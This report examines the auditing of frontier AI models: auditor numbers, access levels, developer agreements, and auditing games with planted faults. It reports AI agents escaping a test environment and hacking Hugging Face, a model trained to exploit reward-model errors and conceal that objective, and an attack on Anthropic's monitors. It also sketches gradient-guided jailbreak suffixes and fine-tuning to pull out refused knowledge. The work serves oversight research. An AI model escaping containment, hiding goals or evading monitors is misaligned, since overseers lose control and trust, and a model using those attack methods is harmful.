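New York City's law on hiring software (Local Law 144) took effect in July 2023 and gave auditors their first legally required work on commercial AI. *Auditing Work* (2024) is based on interviews with 16 people who worked under the law or knew it well. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024) draws policy lessons from the same project, so the two publications are one body of evidence. (Groves reports 15 interviews with 17 people in one place and 17 interviews with 15 people in another.) The researchers sent 42 invitations, and some of the auditors who had published audits under the law did not take part.

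The required calculation is simple. The auditor divides one group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often. If an employer's software passes 30 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. American regulators usually want a justification for anything below 0.8. But the city's law sets no minimum, and an employer whose software scores badly can publish the result and keep using it.

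Auditors had more trouble with other parts of the audit than with the calculation. The law excludes anyone with a financial stake in the product or the employer, yet the interviewees disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate independent auditor. The researchers identified four roles that auditors played, each involving different services. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and the vendors who built the software, and the law did not require vendors to have their products audited.

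Auditors also had to help work out what the law meant. It covers only software that "substantially assists" a hiring decision, which depends on how recruiters use the software as well as on what it does. Two employers with the same product could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether they needed an audit. One auditor was unsure whether the daily fine of $500 to $1,500 applied to each audit or to each job candidate.

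Groves could find only about 20 employers in the city that had completed and published an audit. A shortage of auditors probably doesn't explain this, because most companies considered their tools exempt and so had no reason to hire one. The law gave auditors a standard test that a competent statistician could learn quickly. Frontier models have no equivalent test, so their auditors need to be able to work out what to measure.

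### The skills an audit team needs

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because it can't audit a role it doesn't cover. For a frontier model, the audit team would need people who know how to prepare training data, design reinforcement-learning tasks, run large computing clusters and build monitors, among other things.

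METR was looking for some of the same knowledge in 2024. Its advertisement for research scientists listed several desirable extras:

- making the training and running of large models more efficient;
- setting up distributed systems for many AI agents;
- cybersecurity, fraud and authentication;
- experience at a frontier developer;
- managing outside partnerships.

Chiodo's rule is probably too strict if it means one auditor per role, since a good engineer can cover several. It also leaves out skills that a development team may lack. For example, METR needed someone who understood surveys to find the flaws in Anthropic's staff survey. In *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, says that very few people can answer both technical questions and related ones about how a company governs itself.

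Frontier developers are an obvious place to learn the technical skills auditors need, which makes independence harder to achieve. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports that AI companies and safety officials describe the research community as small and close-knit, and consider developers' employees well suited to evaluating models. One of the lead investigators of the hack by OpenAI's agents is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended. Excluding everyone with such a connection might be fair, but it would also remove some of the people best able to do the work.

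### How many people there are

METR has published more about its staff than most. It had 35 people in August 2026, according to *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* ("AI safety can't fill jobs at $500,000 a year"), an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026) that relayed a Business Insider report. In late November, METR listed 25 technical and seven operations staff, plus its leadership and policy staff.

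Apollo Research has given staff figures for only part of its organisation. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) reported three people in its new San Francisco office and a goal of ten or more by the end of the year. Apollo also has a London team and planned to open a Washington office in June.

The table also includes AVERI, a nonprofit that designs audit standards, and the main government bodies. "Not found" means that no figure turned up, though the organisation may well have published one.

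| Organisation | Headcount | What else bears on its capacity |
|---|---|---|
| METR | 35 (August 2026) | Also does research on measurement |
| Apollo Research | Total not found; 3 in San Francisco (May 2026) | Also sells monitoring software and does policy work |
| Transluce | Not found | Also builds Docent |
| AVERI | Not found | Designs standards for audits |
| UK AI Security Institute | Not found | Partners with METR and helps to fund it |
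| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Not found | Also builds its own tools |
| EU AI Office | Not found | Pays METR for technical help |

Even if the missing numbers were available, their total would overstate how many people are free to audit. METR's staff do some of the EU AI Office's technical work on loss of control, so adding the two organisations' capacity together would count that work twice. At Apollo, the team that studies scheming now treats evaluations as its second priority, after research into how scheming arises.

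A small staff can still cover a lot. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR published its *Frontier Risk Report* on four companies between March and June, and in the same period evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, reviewed companies' own risk assessments, released software for running evaluations and published several pieces of research. Gyges may be right that METR has too few people to check Anthropic the way a regulator checks a bank, but 35 people are enough to assess several companies less deeply.

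### Pay and the competition for staff

In 2024, METR advertised research scientist jobs at $158,000 to $365,000 a year. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, an advertisement from early 2026, offered a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000, and possibly much more for exceptional candidates. By August the highest advertised salary was $503,000. The jobs may not be exactly comparable, but the bottom of the range rose by 58% from 2024 to early 2026.

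METR's founder, Beth Barnes, would like the organization to be many times larger, but there aren't enough suitable people, according to an article in 金融界. She says money is no longer the main constraint. Governments, companies and even religious groups have asked METR for help understanding or testing AI.

Apollo Research (2024) described nearly the opposite problem in December 2024. It had hired five more full-time staff in six months, and its first-choice candidates had accepted every offer, but its leaders were spending much of their time raising money. These are different organisations, so the contrast is only weak evidence that the bottleneck has moved from funding to people. METR also reported strong interest from candidates in its progress report, although an employer can have many applicants and few who can do the job.

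There is little direct evidence that developers are outbidding auditors. METR's *Careers* page describes its base salaries as competitive with those of the top AI companies. But base salary excludes shares, which a nonprofit can't offer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions Anthropic's recent "blockbuster" stock-market listing. Some Anthropic employees may now hold shares worth far more than an auditor's salary.

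People also leave developers for auditing organizations. Curi reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. One such move shows only that higher pay, if the developer was offering it, doesn't keep everyone. To tell whether auditing organizations are losing the competition for staff, we would need to know how many people decline their offers, where those people go instead, and how many of their staff leave for developers each year.

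### How long an audit takes

The number of people needed depends heavily on how long each audit lasts, and recent audits have varied enormously in length. The table includes only time spent inside the company, so the total effort was larger in each case.

| Work | People | Time inside the company | Person-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's investigation of the OpenAI hack | 3 | 6 days | 0.6 |
| METR's attack on Anthropic's monitors | 1 | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
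| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | At least 2 | 6 weeks | At least 2.8 |
| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | 24 |

The largest of these audits takes about 40 times as much labour as the smallest, so a statement such as "the field can do 20 audits a year" means very little by itself. Some of the difference comes from scope. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an examination of only the company's internal alignment evaluations after training, while Apollo will look at training, evaluations and internal use.

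METR's most recent work at Anthropic falls in between. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had brought six METR employees into its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Three weeks later, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If all six worked on it full-time for those three weeks, the assessment took about four person-months. They may have started before the announcement, and others at METR may have helped.

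### Six people at six companies

Under the White House accord, six companies are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. Apollo Research's pilot took six people four months, so repeating it once at each company would take 144 person-months, or 12 person-years.

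This is about a third of a year's work for everyone at METR, or nearly half a year's work for its 25 listed technical staff. Several organisations could do it together if they put off other projects. How they organise the work affects how many people they need at one time, but not the total amount of work.

| Arrangement | People needed at once | Time to finish all six | Age of the first result by then |
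|---|---|---|---|
| One team visits each company in turn | 6 | 24 months | 20 months |
| Two teams take three companies each | 12 | 12 months | 8 months |
| Six teams start together | 36 | 4 months | New |

A single team would need no new recruits, but its first result would be nearly two years old by the time it finished. Six teams would need more people than METR employs, including its managers and operations staff.

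Stricter proposals would require more than one round of evaluations. Irwin describes a Massachusetts bill that would require an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. If each evaluation took as much work as Apollo's pilot, evaluating the six companies would occupy 36 people permanently. Stationing six people at each company, as in METR's arrangement at Anthropic, would also require 36.

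This effort would answer only Apollo's questions about subversion. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four broad kinds of risk. If each needed as much work as Apollo's questions, the permanent staff would rise to 144 people.

Some of these assumptions are probably too pessimistic. Apollo is doing this for the first time, and a second team could reuse its tools and much of its plan. One set of interviews could serve several parts of an audit. Nvidia mainly sells chips, so an audit there might look quite different. But the calculation leaves out preparation, writing, holidays and management, as well as every developer outside the accord. It also treats the 36 people as interchangeable, when an expert on reinforcement learning can't stand in for an expert on network security.

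Auditors could probably examine one narrow question at every major American developer in 2027. Continuously examining several kinds of risk would require a considerably larger workforce than METR's, and without the missing headcounts it is hard to say how much of that workforce already exists elsewhere.

### How far AI could stretch the staff

AI models already do much of the reading in large investigations, which should reduce the number of people an audit needs. They seem much less helpful for designing the tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements of what models can do. For one of the new tasks, METR asked models to invent evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports.

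METR's staff were judging the kind of work they do themselves, and they may have high or unusual standards. It would help to know how many evaluations by new hires would have passed the same test. Still, the result fits what METR found in the spring. Agents could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check, but they were much weaker at tasks that required strategic judgement or an understanding of an adversary. An auditor who suspects a company is hiding something needs both abilities.

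The work that AI can't do therefore limits how much time it can save. Suppose that 60% of the work in the six-company example is reading records and running tests, and that AI makes this part ten times faster. The other 40% still takes as long as before, so the total falls from 12 person-years to 12 × (0.40 + 0.06), or about 5.5. Even if the reading and testing took no time, 4.8 person-years of work would remain. All of it would be judgement, so it would need the scarcest people.

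### Finding more auditors

Training more auditors is the slowest remedy. Frazier teaches courses that cover some of the necessary skills, but Irwin reports that preparing enough people may take longer than many advocates realise. Nat Purser, AVERI's director of US policy, calls ongoing auditing "a really intensive ask" but thinks the field can manage it with a concerted effort.

Recruiting doesn't always add to the supply of auditors. In the spring, METR hired researchers from leading PhD programmes, which brought new people into auditing. It also gave full-time jobs to some of its contractors, who were already doing this kind of work, though they may then have had more hours for METR. When one auditing organisation hires from another, the total number of auditors doesn't change.

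Established firms could supply people much faster. Schellman, which assesses companies' cybersecurity, already sells accredited AI assurance. Its chief executive, who has an obvious commercial interest, argues for better auditing in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026). Booz Allen, a large defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients. The accounting firm Deloitte had an AI ethics lead in Britain as early as 2022, and *Who Audits the Auditors?* draws on an interview with that person as a contracted auditor.

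Such firms know how to collect evidence, protect confidential files and check whether staff follow a policy. This should make them useful for audits of security and governance, and giving them that work would free specialists for the rest. But a background in network security doesn't prepare someone to judge whether a training run rewarded subversion. Eric Syphard, Booz Allen's head of AI, told Curi that many existing evaluations measure only performance and leave out, for example, how often a model writes code with security flaws or how much its answers vary.

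A shared institution could help buyers tell which of these firms are competent. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body that would accredit and fund evaluators. Accreditation alone would not train anyone, and strict requirements might reduce the number of auditors at first. Steady funding could matter more, because it would help organisations take on trainees who can't yet lead an audit.

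Representative Sara Jacobs told Transformer, the publication Irwin writes for, that a bill in preparation would have the government do some of the auditing while private organisations expand. This would ease the shortage in the meantime only if the government could find people whom METR and Apollo were not also trying to hire.

Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. These companies employ many of the people with the necessary skills, so this would solve the shortage almost at once. Curi notes that some consider it unlikely because the companies compete fiercely, and each would also reveal its most valuable secrets to a rival.

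### The figures that would settle it

The number of auditors needed is the number of companies, times the audits per company each year, times the person-years per audit, divided by the share of working time that auditors can spend on audits. Six companies with three audits each per year, at two person-years per audit, would need 6 × 3 × 2 / 0.6 = 60 auditors if auditors can spend 60% of their time on audits. If each audit took half a person-year, 15 auditors would be enough.

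Legislators can decide how many companies need an audit and how often. Auditors would have to supply the other figures, starting with the hours each specialist spends on an audit at a stated level of assurance. This is the most valuable missing figure because the known examples differ so much. Apollo and Transluce could provide it for their pilots by publishing how many hours their staff spent on each question and which questions they dropped for lack of time.

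A count of auditors by speciality would be more useful than a total. If only four of 200 auditors understood large training runs, they couldn't examine training at six companies at once. Employers would also need to report how long their specialist vacancies stay open, how many candidates turn them down to work for an AI developer, and how many months a new recruit needs before leading part of an audit. A repeat of the 2022 survey, limited to people who have examined a frontier model, could collect most of this in a few months.

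## How much access auditors need and how much they get

Hiring more auditors achieves little if developers show them only what any customer can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes what auditors gain from each additional kind of access. At the time, outsiders testing the leading companies' private models had mostly been limited to sending inputs and reading outputs. Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which has since sought deeper access for its own evaluators.

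"Outside-the-box" access, a fourth category added to the usual three, covers information about how a developer built and uses a system, such as its training data, source code, documents and internal test results.

### What each kind of access adds

With black-box access, an auditor can run standard tests, write attacks by hand, or develop an attack on an open model and try it on the closed one. That is enough to find out whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice in Spanish than in English. But if the chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked its answer. The auditor therefore doesn't know what someone who stole the model and ran it without the filter could get from it. Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing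 the underlying fault.

Grey-box access can include the probabilities that the model assigned to each possible next word. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain request once in 200 attempts. An auditor who makes 100 attempts has a 61% chance (0.995<sup>100</sup>) of never seeing one. If the model's first word determines whether it refuses or complies, the auditor could see the 0.5% risk in the probabilities on the first attempt. The auditor could also reword the request and check whether the probability of complying rises, even while the model still refuses.

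White-box access adds gradients, which measure how a small change to each part of the input would affect a given output. Suppose an auditor wants to add 20 word fragments to a forbidden request so that the model complies, and can choose each from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are about two million ways to change one of the 20. Without gradients, the auditor has to try candidates one at a time, but a single gradient calculation gives a rough ranking of all two million. Withstanding an attack guided by gradients is therefore a much harder test for a model than withstanding guesses.

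An auditor with white-box access can also fine-tune the model. If the model refuses every question about dangerous viruses, the auditor can briefly retrain it on examples of complying with requests that don't involve virology, then ask again. Accurate answers would suggest that the model already had the knowledge, and that anyone who stole the weights could extract it.

A developer can let an auditor run any calculation on a model without letting the auditor copy the weights, an arrangement Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access.

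Even then, the auditor may not know what the developer trained the model on. A model might score highly on a biology test because the questions were in its training data. An auditor with access to the data can check for this and write new questions if necessary. An audit therefore has a large gap if the developer provides only the model or only the records.

### Documents and conversations

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report illustrates what confidential documents can add. In the public version, the company reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two, but did not disclose how close to two its estimate was. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR read. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too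 low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

AI models can now do much of the reading, so Chiodo's warning that a million documents may help an auditor no more than none seems too strong. METR's investigators used AI models to learn a good deal from the records of the hack by OpenAI's agents. But auditors usually find only what they thought to search for. An employee might mention that the team changed a monitor in June, or that the failed tests are in a folder with an unremarkable name. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says of employees: "They help you find your blind spots." Employees can also misremember things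 or protect their colleagues, so auditors still need the records to check what they hear.

### The case for limiting access

In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as testing inputs and outputs, than "direct access to source code". Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google had a point about source code, because the code that runs a neural network reveals little about what the network has learned, but the same argument doesn't apply to weights, training records or staff.

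Developers have a stronger case for secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety: some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Both are reasons to limit what auditors publish, but they are reasons to limit what auditors see only if auditors might leak or lose the information.

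METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had targeted it twice that year. In March, thieves stole a key for using public models and ran up a substantial bill in credits. In May, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security. It also restricts what its own staff know, and in a February description METR (2026) says it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within the organisation.

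Embedding auditors in the company reduces this risk, because they can work on the developer's own machines and take little information away. GovAI argues that this allows deeper access under stronger security controls. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic gave METR's staff company equipment and workspace.

Another objection to giving auditors internal access is that inside tools don't always find more. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent usually relied on user sampling, which needs no view of internal activity, to expose the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers. This is a reason to doubt some interpretability tools, but a weak reason to refuse access, since an auditor with internal access can still run every outside test. In a 2025 auditing game, the team without internal access was the only one that failed to find the planted fault.

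### METR's *Frontier Risk Report*

By early 2026, METR had probably negotiated the deepest access of any outside group working across several companies. For an assessment covering 16 February to 16 March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw written reasoning. They also gave METR non-public information about the models' abilities, how they used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was going.

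METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response.

METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments, but not robust ones. That conclusion depended partly on how well the companies monitored the agents. METR could test the models directly but relied much more on the companies for facts about monitoring. Anthropic was a partial exception, because a METR employee had attacked its monitors in a separate exercise that an Anthropic employee initiated. METR apparently had no comparable test at the other three companies.

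Any company could also have withdrawn at any point before it approved the release of its information, and METR would not have told the public. Readers therefore can't tell from the list of four whether other companies took part and then withdrew, for example because they expected embarrassing results.

METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with these companies affected its decisions. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Cutting weak claims is normal editing, but METR's wish to preserve access may have made it stricter about criticism than about praise. METR stands by its conclusions and wants clearer rules on disclosure next time.

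### Employee-like access at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture announced that each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access comparable to an employee's, which should let evaluators watch models develop during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and talk directly to staff. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

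On 15 October, Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. It was also working with SecureBio, a group that evaluates biological risks, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had hacked.

METR lists a second risk assessment exercise, which ran from August to October. This appears to be its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, so it covers one company instead of four. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. The two ends of that range would have very different implications, but outsiders can do little to narrow it because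 of Anthropic's redactions.

In a smaller METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under terms that predated the new access and saw only one internal document.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR saw | Company's control over publication | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier Risk Report*, May | Internal models and non-public information from four companies | Could redact its own information or withdraw silently | Some supporting detail |
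| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, 20 October | One internal report | Could veto or redact | Nothing |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, 5 November | Extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR's review with the least access was published without redactions, although Anthropic could have blocked it. When METR had the most access, it reached a more important conclusion, but readers largely have to take that conclusion on trust. The subjects differed, so access isn't the only explanation for these results. But auditors who see more secrets will usually have more evidence that they can't publish.

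### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the versions it was considering for release. OpenAI reported their findings in its own publications "where possible and relevant".

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised much more on 12 September 2026, when he said that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Ten days later, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One principle was that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before an assessor published them. Security researchers often give software companies this time, which protects users if the fix is quick but can also delay bad news.

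On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, including Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

| Assessor | Question | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developer, and would anyone notice? | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
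| Goodfire | What can models' internal activity reveal about problems in training? | Model internals |
| METR | Did the largest reinforcement-learning run to date produce misbehaviour that OpenAI missed? | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating? | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |

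METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run, and has tentatively agreed to test OpenAI's monitors too. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

Transluce can test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish those results. This is a serious restriction because some of the most worrying risks come from internal models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company, will receive the complete findings. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access during the six weeks, and will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI refused.

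GovAI recommended that audits start with the monitoring of internal agents, their permissions and security controls, and model alignment. OpenAI's first phase covers alignment and monitoring, but none of the four assessments appears to focus on permissions. Permissions deserve their own audit because the agents that hacked Hugging Face had first escaped from an isolated test environment.

### What Apollo may publish

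Apollo will publish two reports. One will cover whether training rewarded subversion, and the other will cover evaluations, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect subversive reasoning. Each will state the methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions that Apollo couldn't assess.

OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, even if that information is the evidence for one of Apollo Research's conclusions. It cannot request them merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo calls its right to describe the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers this right an essential part of the pilot.

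A stricter rule applies to what staff say. Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that staff switched off a monitor for a week during training. Apollo could publish this if the monitor's logs had a matching gap. Otherwise, it would need OpenAI to confirm the account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo couldn't publish the account, but it could say that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions.

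The rule has a reasonable purpose, since an employee may be mistaken and a published rumour could do unfair damage. But it gives OpenAI the most control over unrecorded facts, which are the ones auditors most need conversations to learn.

OpenAI also approves in advance which employees can speak freely with Apollo. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, NPR reports. An employee therefore can't disclose anything embarrassing to Apollo without OpenAI knowing who it was.

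### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Von Arx complains that all four assessors have narrow scopes, that only two seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. An employee with these limits would struggle to do their job.

By early December, Apollo was complaining too. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale think Apollo may be unable to reach a definitive result. Finding no problems in that part would reveal little about the rest of the model's training, and less about other models.

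OpenAI says the assessors have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The company told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Transluce's agreement partly supports this account, because both sides intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

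OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge. The accord is much easier to satisfy, so OpenAI may have fulfilled it without keeping the pledge. Mowshowitz still welcomes the agreements, since no one forced OpenAI to make them.

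### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026, between Altman's pledge and these agreements, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called it a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

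The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. According to NPR, Korbak had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that communications about the dismissals had made people less willing to disagree openly about safety.

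Outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule. The effect on audits could be similar either way, because employees who are unsure which conversations could get them fired have good reason to say less. Auditors could ask for a written rule, agreed before they arrive, that lists what staff may tell them and protects anyone who follows it. OpenAI's approved list gives the people on it some of that clarity. A confidential channel to the board committee that receives Transluce's findings could help everyone else.

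Korbak later called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. Korbak has inside knowledge of the work but is also in a dispute with OpenAI, so the published terms are better evidence of how much access the assessors have.

### Testing whether access is the main limit

An experiment could separate a lack of access from a lack of skill. Researchers would plant 20 faults in a developer's systems and records, then send in ordinary and expert teams with different levels of access. The results might look like these invented ones:

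| | Customer-level access | Employee-like access |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | Finds 4 of 20 | Finds 13 of 20 |
| Expert team | Finds 5 of 20 | Finds 15 of 20 |

Here, better access adds nine or ten discoveries and greater expertise adds one or two, so access is the main limit. If experts with customer-level access found 12 faults and the ordinary team with employee-like access found only five, skill would matter more. No developer is likely to allow such a comparison soon, but the pilots at OpenAI could provide weaker evidence. Apollo will list the questions it couldn't assess, and Transluce will list the requests that OpenAI refused. If most of the unanswered questions depended on refused requests, access was the problem. If the auditors had the material but no good way to interpret it, they needed better methods or more expertise.

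Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argues that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. METR's study of Anthropic supports this. METR says Anthropic's own researchers were also significantly uncertain how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. Those researchers had an employee's access, so access alone was not enough to settle how to interpret that evidence.

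## Whether audit methods find faults known to be there

When an auditor finds nothing wrong, the model may be sound, or it may be faulty and the audit poor. Usually nobody learns which unless a fault later causes an incident. Doctors can check a screening test against a biopsy, but AI auditors have no second examination that reliable. Researchers therefore run auditing games, in which they plant a fault in a model, hide it from the auditors, and compare the auditors' report with what they planted.

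Two rates describe how well an auditor does. The hit rate is the share of faulty models in which the auditor finds the fault, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound models in which the auditor reports one. Suppose an auditor examines ten faulty models and ten sound ones, and reports faults in nine of the faulty ones and six of the sound ones. The hit rate is 90%, but the false-alarm rate is 60%. An auditor who reported a fault in every model without looking would have a hit rate of 100%. Games that contain only faulty models, including two of the best-known ones, can't measure the false-alarm rate.

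The organisers also have to decide what counts as finding a fault. An auditor may notice a strange behaviour without working out its cause, and a developer who corrects only the behaviour may leave the cause in place.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which four teams of researchers investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, knowing that something was wrong with it but not what. The model's hidden objective was to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. It had learned about 52 such errors, all invented, including one of giving high marks to recipes with chocolate. As a result it had odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. It had also learned not to admit its objective.

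After a period of open exploration, the organisers gave each team one of the model's odd habits and asked what caused it and what other habits had the same cause. To win, a team had to identify the reward-model errors as the cause and list all the habits they produced. Three of the four teams won.

All three winning teams had a sample of the training data. Two of them could also use sparse autoencoders, and the third could prompt the model freely. The losing team had no training data and could use the model only as an ordinary customer could.

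Every winning team made its breakthrough by finding a very small set of documents about reward-model errors. After that, a team could read the full list of errors or ask the model for it. In the best-performing team, a single researcher found these documents after 90 minutes. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked at which features became active, and followed those features to the training documents that activated them most. Other tactics produced clues. When auditors asked the model to rate its own character, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When they wrote the start of a "hidden scratchpad" for it to continue, it sometimes revealed that it was taking care not to mention reward models.

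Anthropic found that an ordinary search by meaning, using the same sentence about concerning behaviours, found the same documents as the autoencoder equally well. The autoencoder's success was therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that the auditors had extracted something the model was hiding. The autoencoder had a clearer advantage when the auditor started from a symptom. A search for documents similar to a chocolate omelette recipe returned only more recipes, while the features active as the model wrote the recipe included some about reward-model errors. The researchers switched those features on and off and showed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

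Three wins out of four are too few to estimate precisely how often such teams would succeed. The exact 95% interval for the success rate *p* runs from about 19% to about 99%, so the result is consistent with teams that usually fail and with teams that almost always succeed. At the lower end, the chance of three or more wins is 2.5%, so 4*p*³(1 − *p*) + *p*⁴ = 0.025. At the upper end, the chance of three or fewer wins is 2.5%, so 1 − *p*⁴ = 0.025. This calculation assumes that all four teams had the same chance of success, although their access differed.

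The evidence that access to training data helps is also weaker than it looks. Only the team without the data lost, but if access made no difference and one of the four teams lost by chance, it would be that team one time in four. How the other three teams won is stronger evidence, because they all relied on documents that the losing team couldn't see.

### The same fault in a second model

Some of the techniques may depend on details of the target. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the faulty model using Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download. They tried questioning it outside its usual role as an assistant, either by having it write the user's next message or by having it continue a third-person text about why "the assistant" behaves strangely.

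In the original model, the first technique revealed something about reward-model errors in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. In the rebuilt model, both rates fell to nearly zero. The researchers took 100 samples with each technique. At the original rates, they would have expected about one revealing answer from the first technique and eleven from the second, so only the second result is a real failure.

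An autoencoder found a feature that became active when the rebuilt model exploited the errors. In the unmodified Llama model, the same feature mostly responds to chemistry and other technical text. An auditor who saw it in a list might easily have overlooked it, but the researchers didn't run a second game to test this.

### How auditing agents did

Later in 2025, Anthropic gave the original game to an AI investigator. Working alone under realistic conditions, the investigator solved it 13% of the time. When another agent combined the findings of many investigators, the success rate rose to 42%.

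Pooling answers could in principle do better than that. If ten investigators each had an independent 13% chance of being right, at least one would be right 75% of the time. But whoever combines their answers would still have to recognise the right one among the wrong ones.

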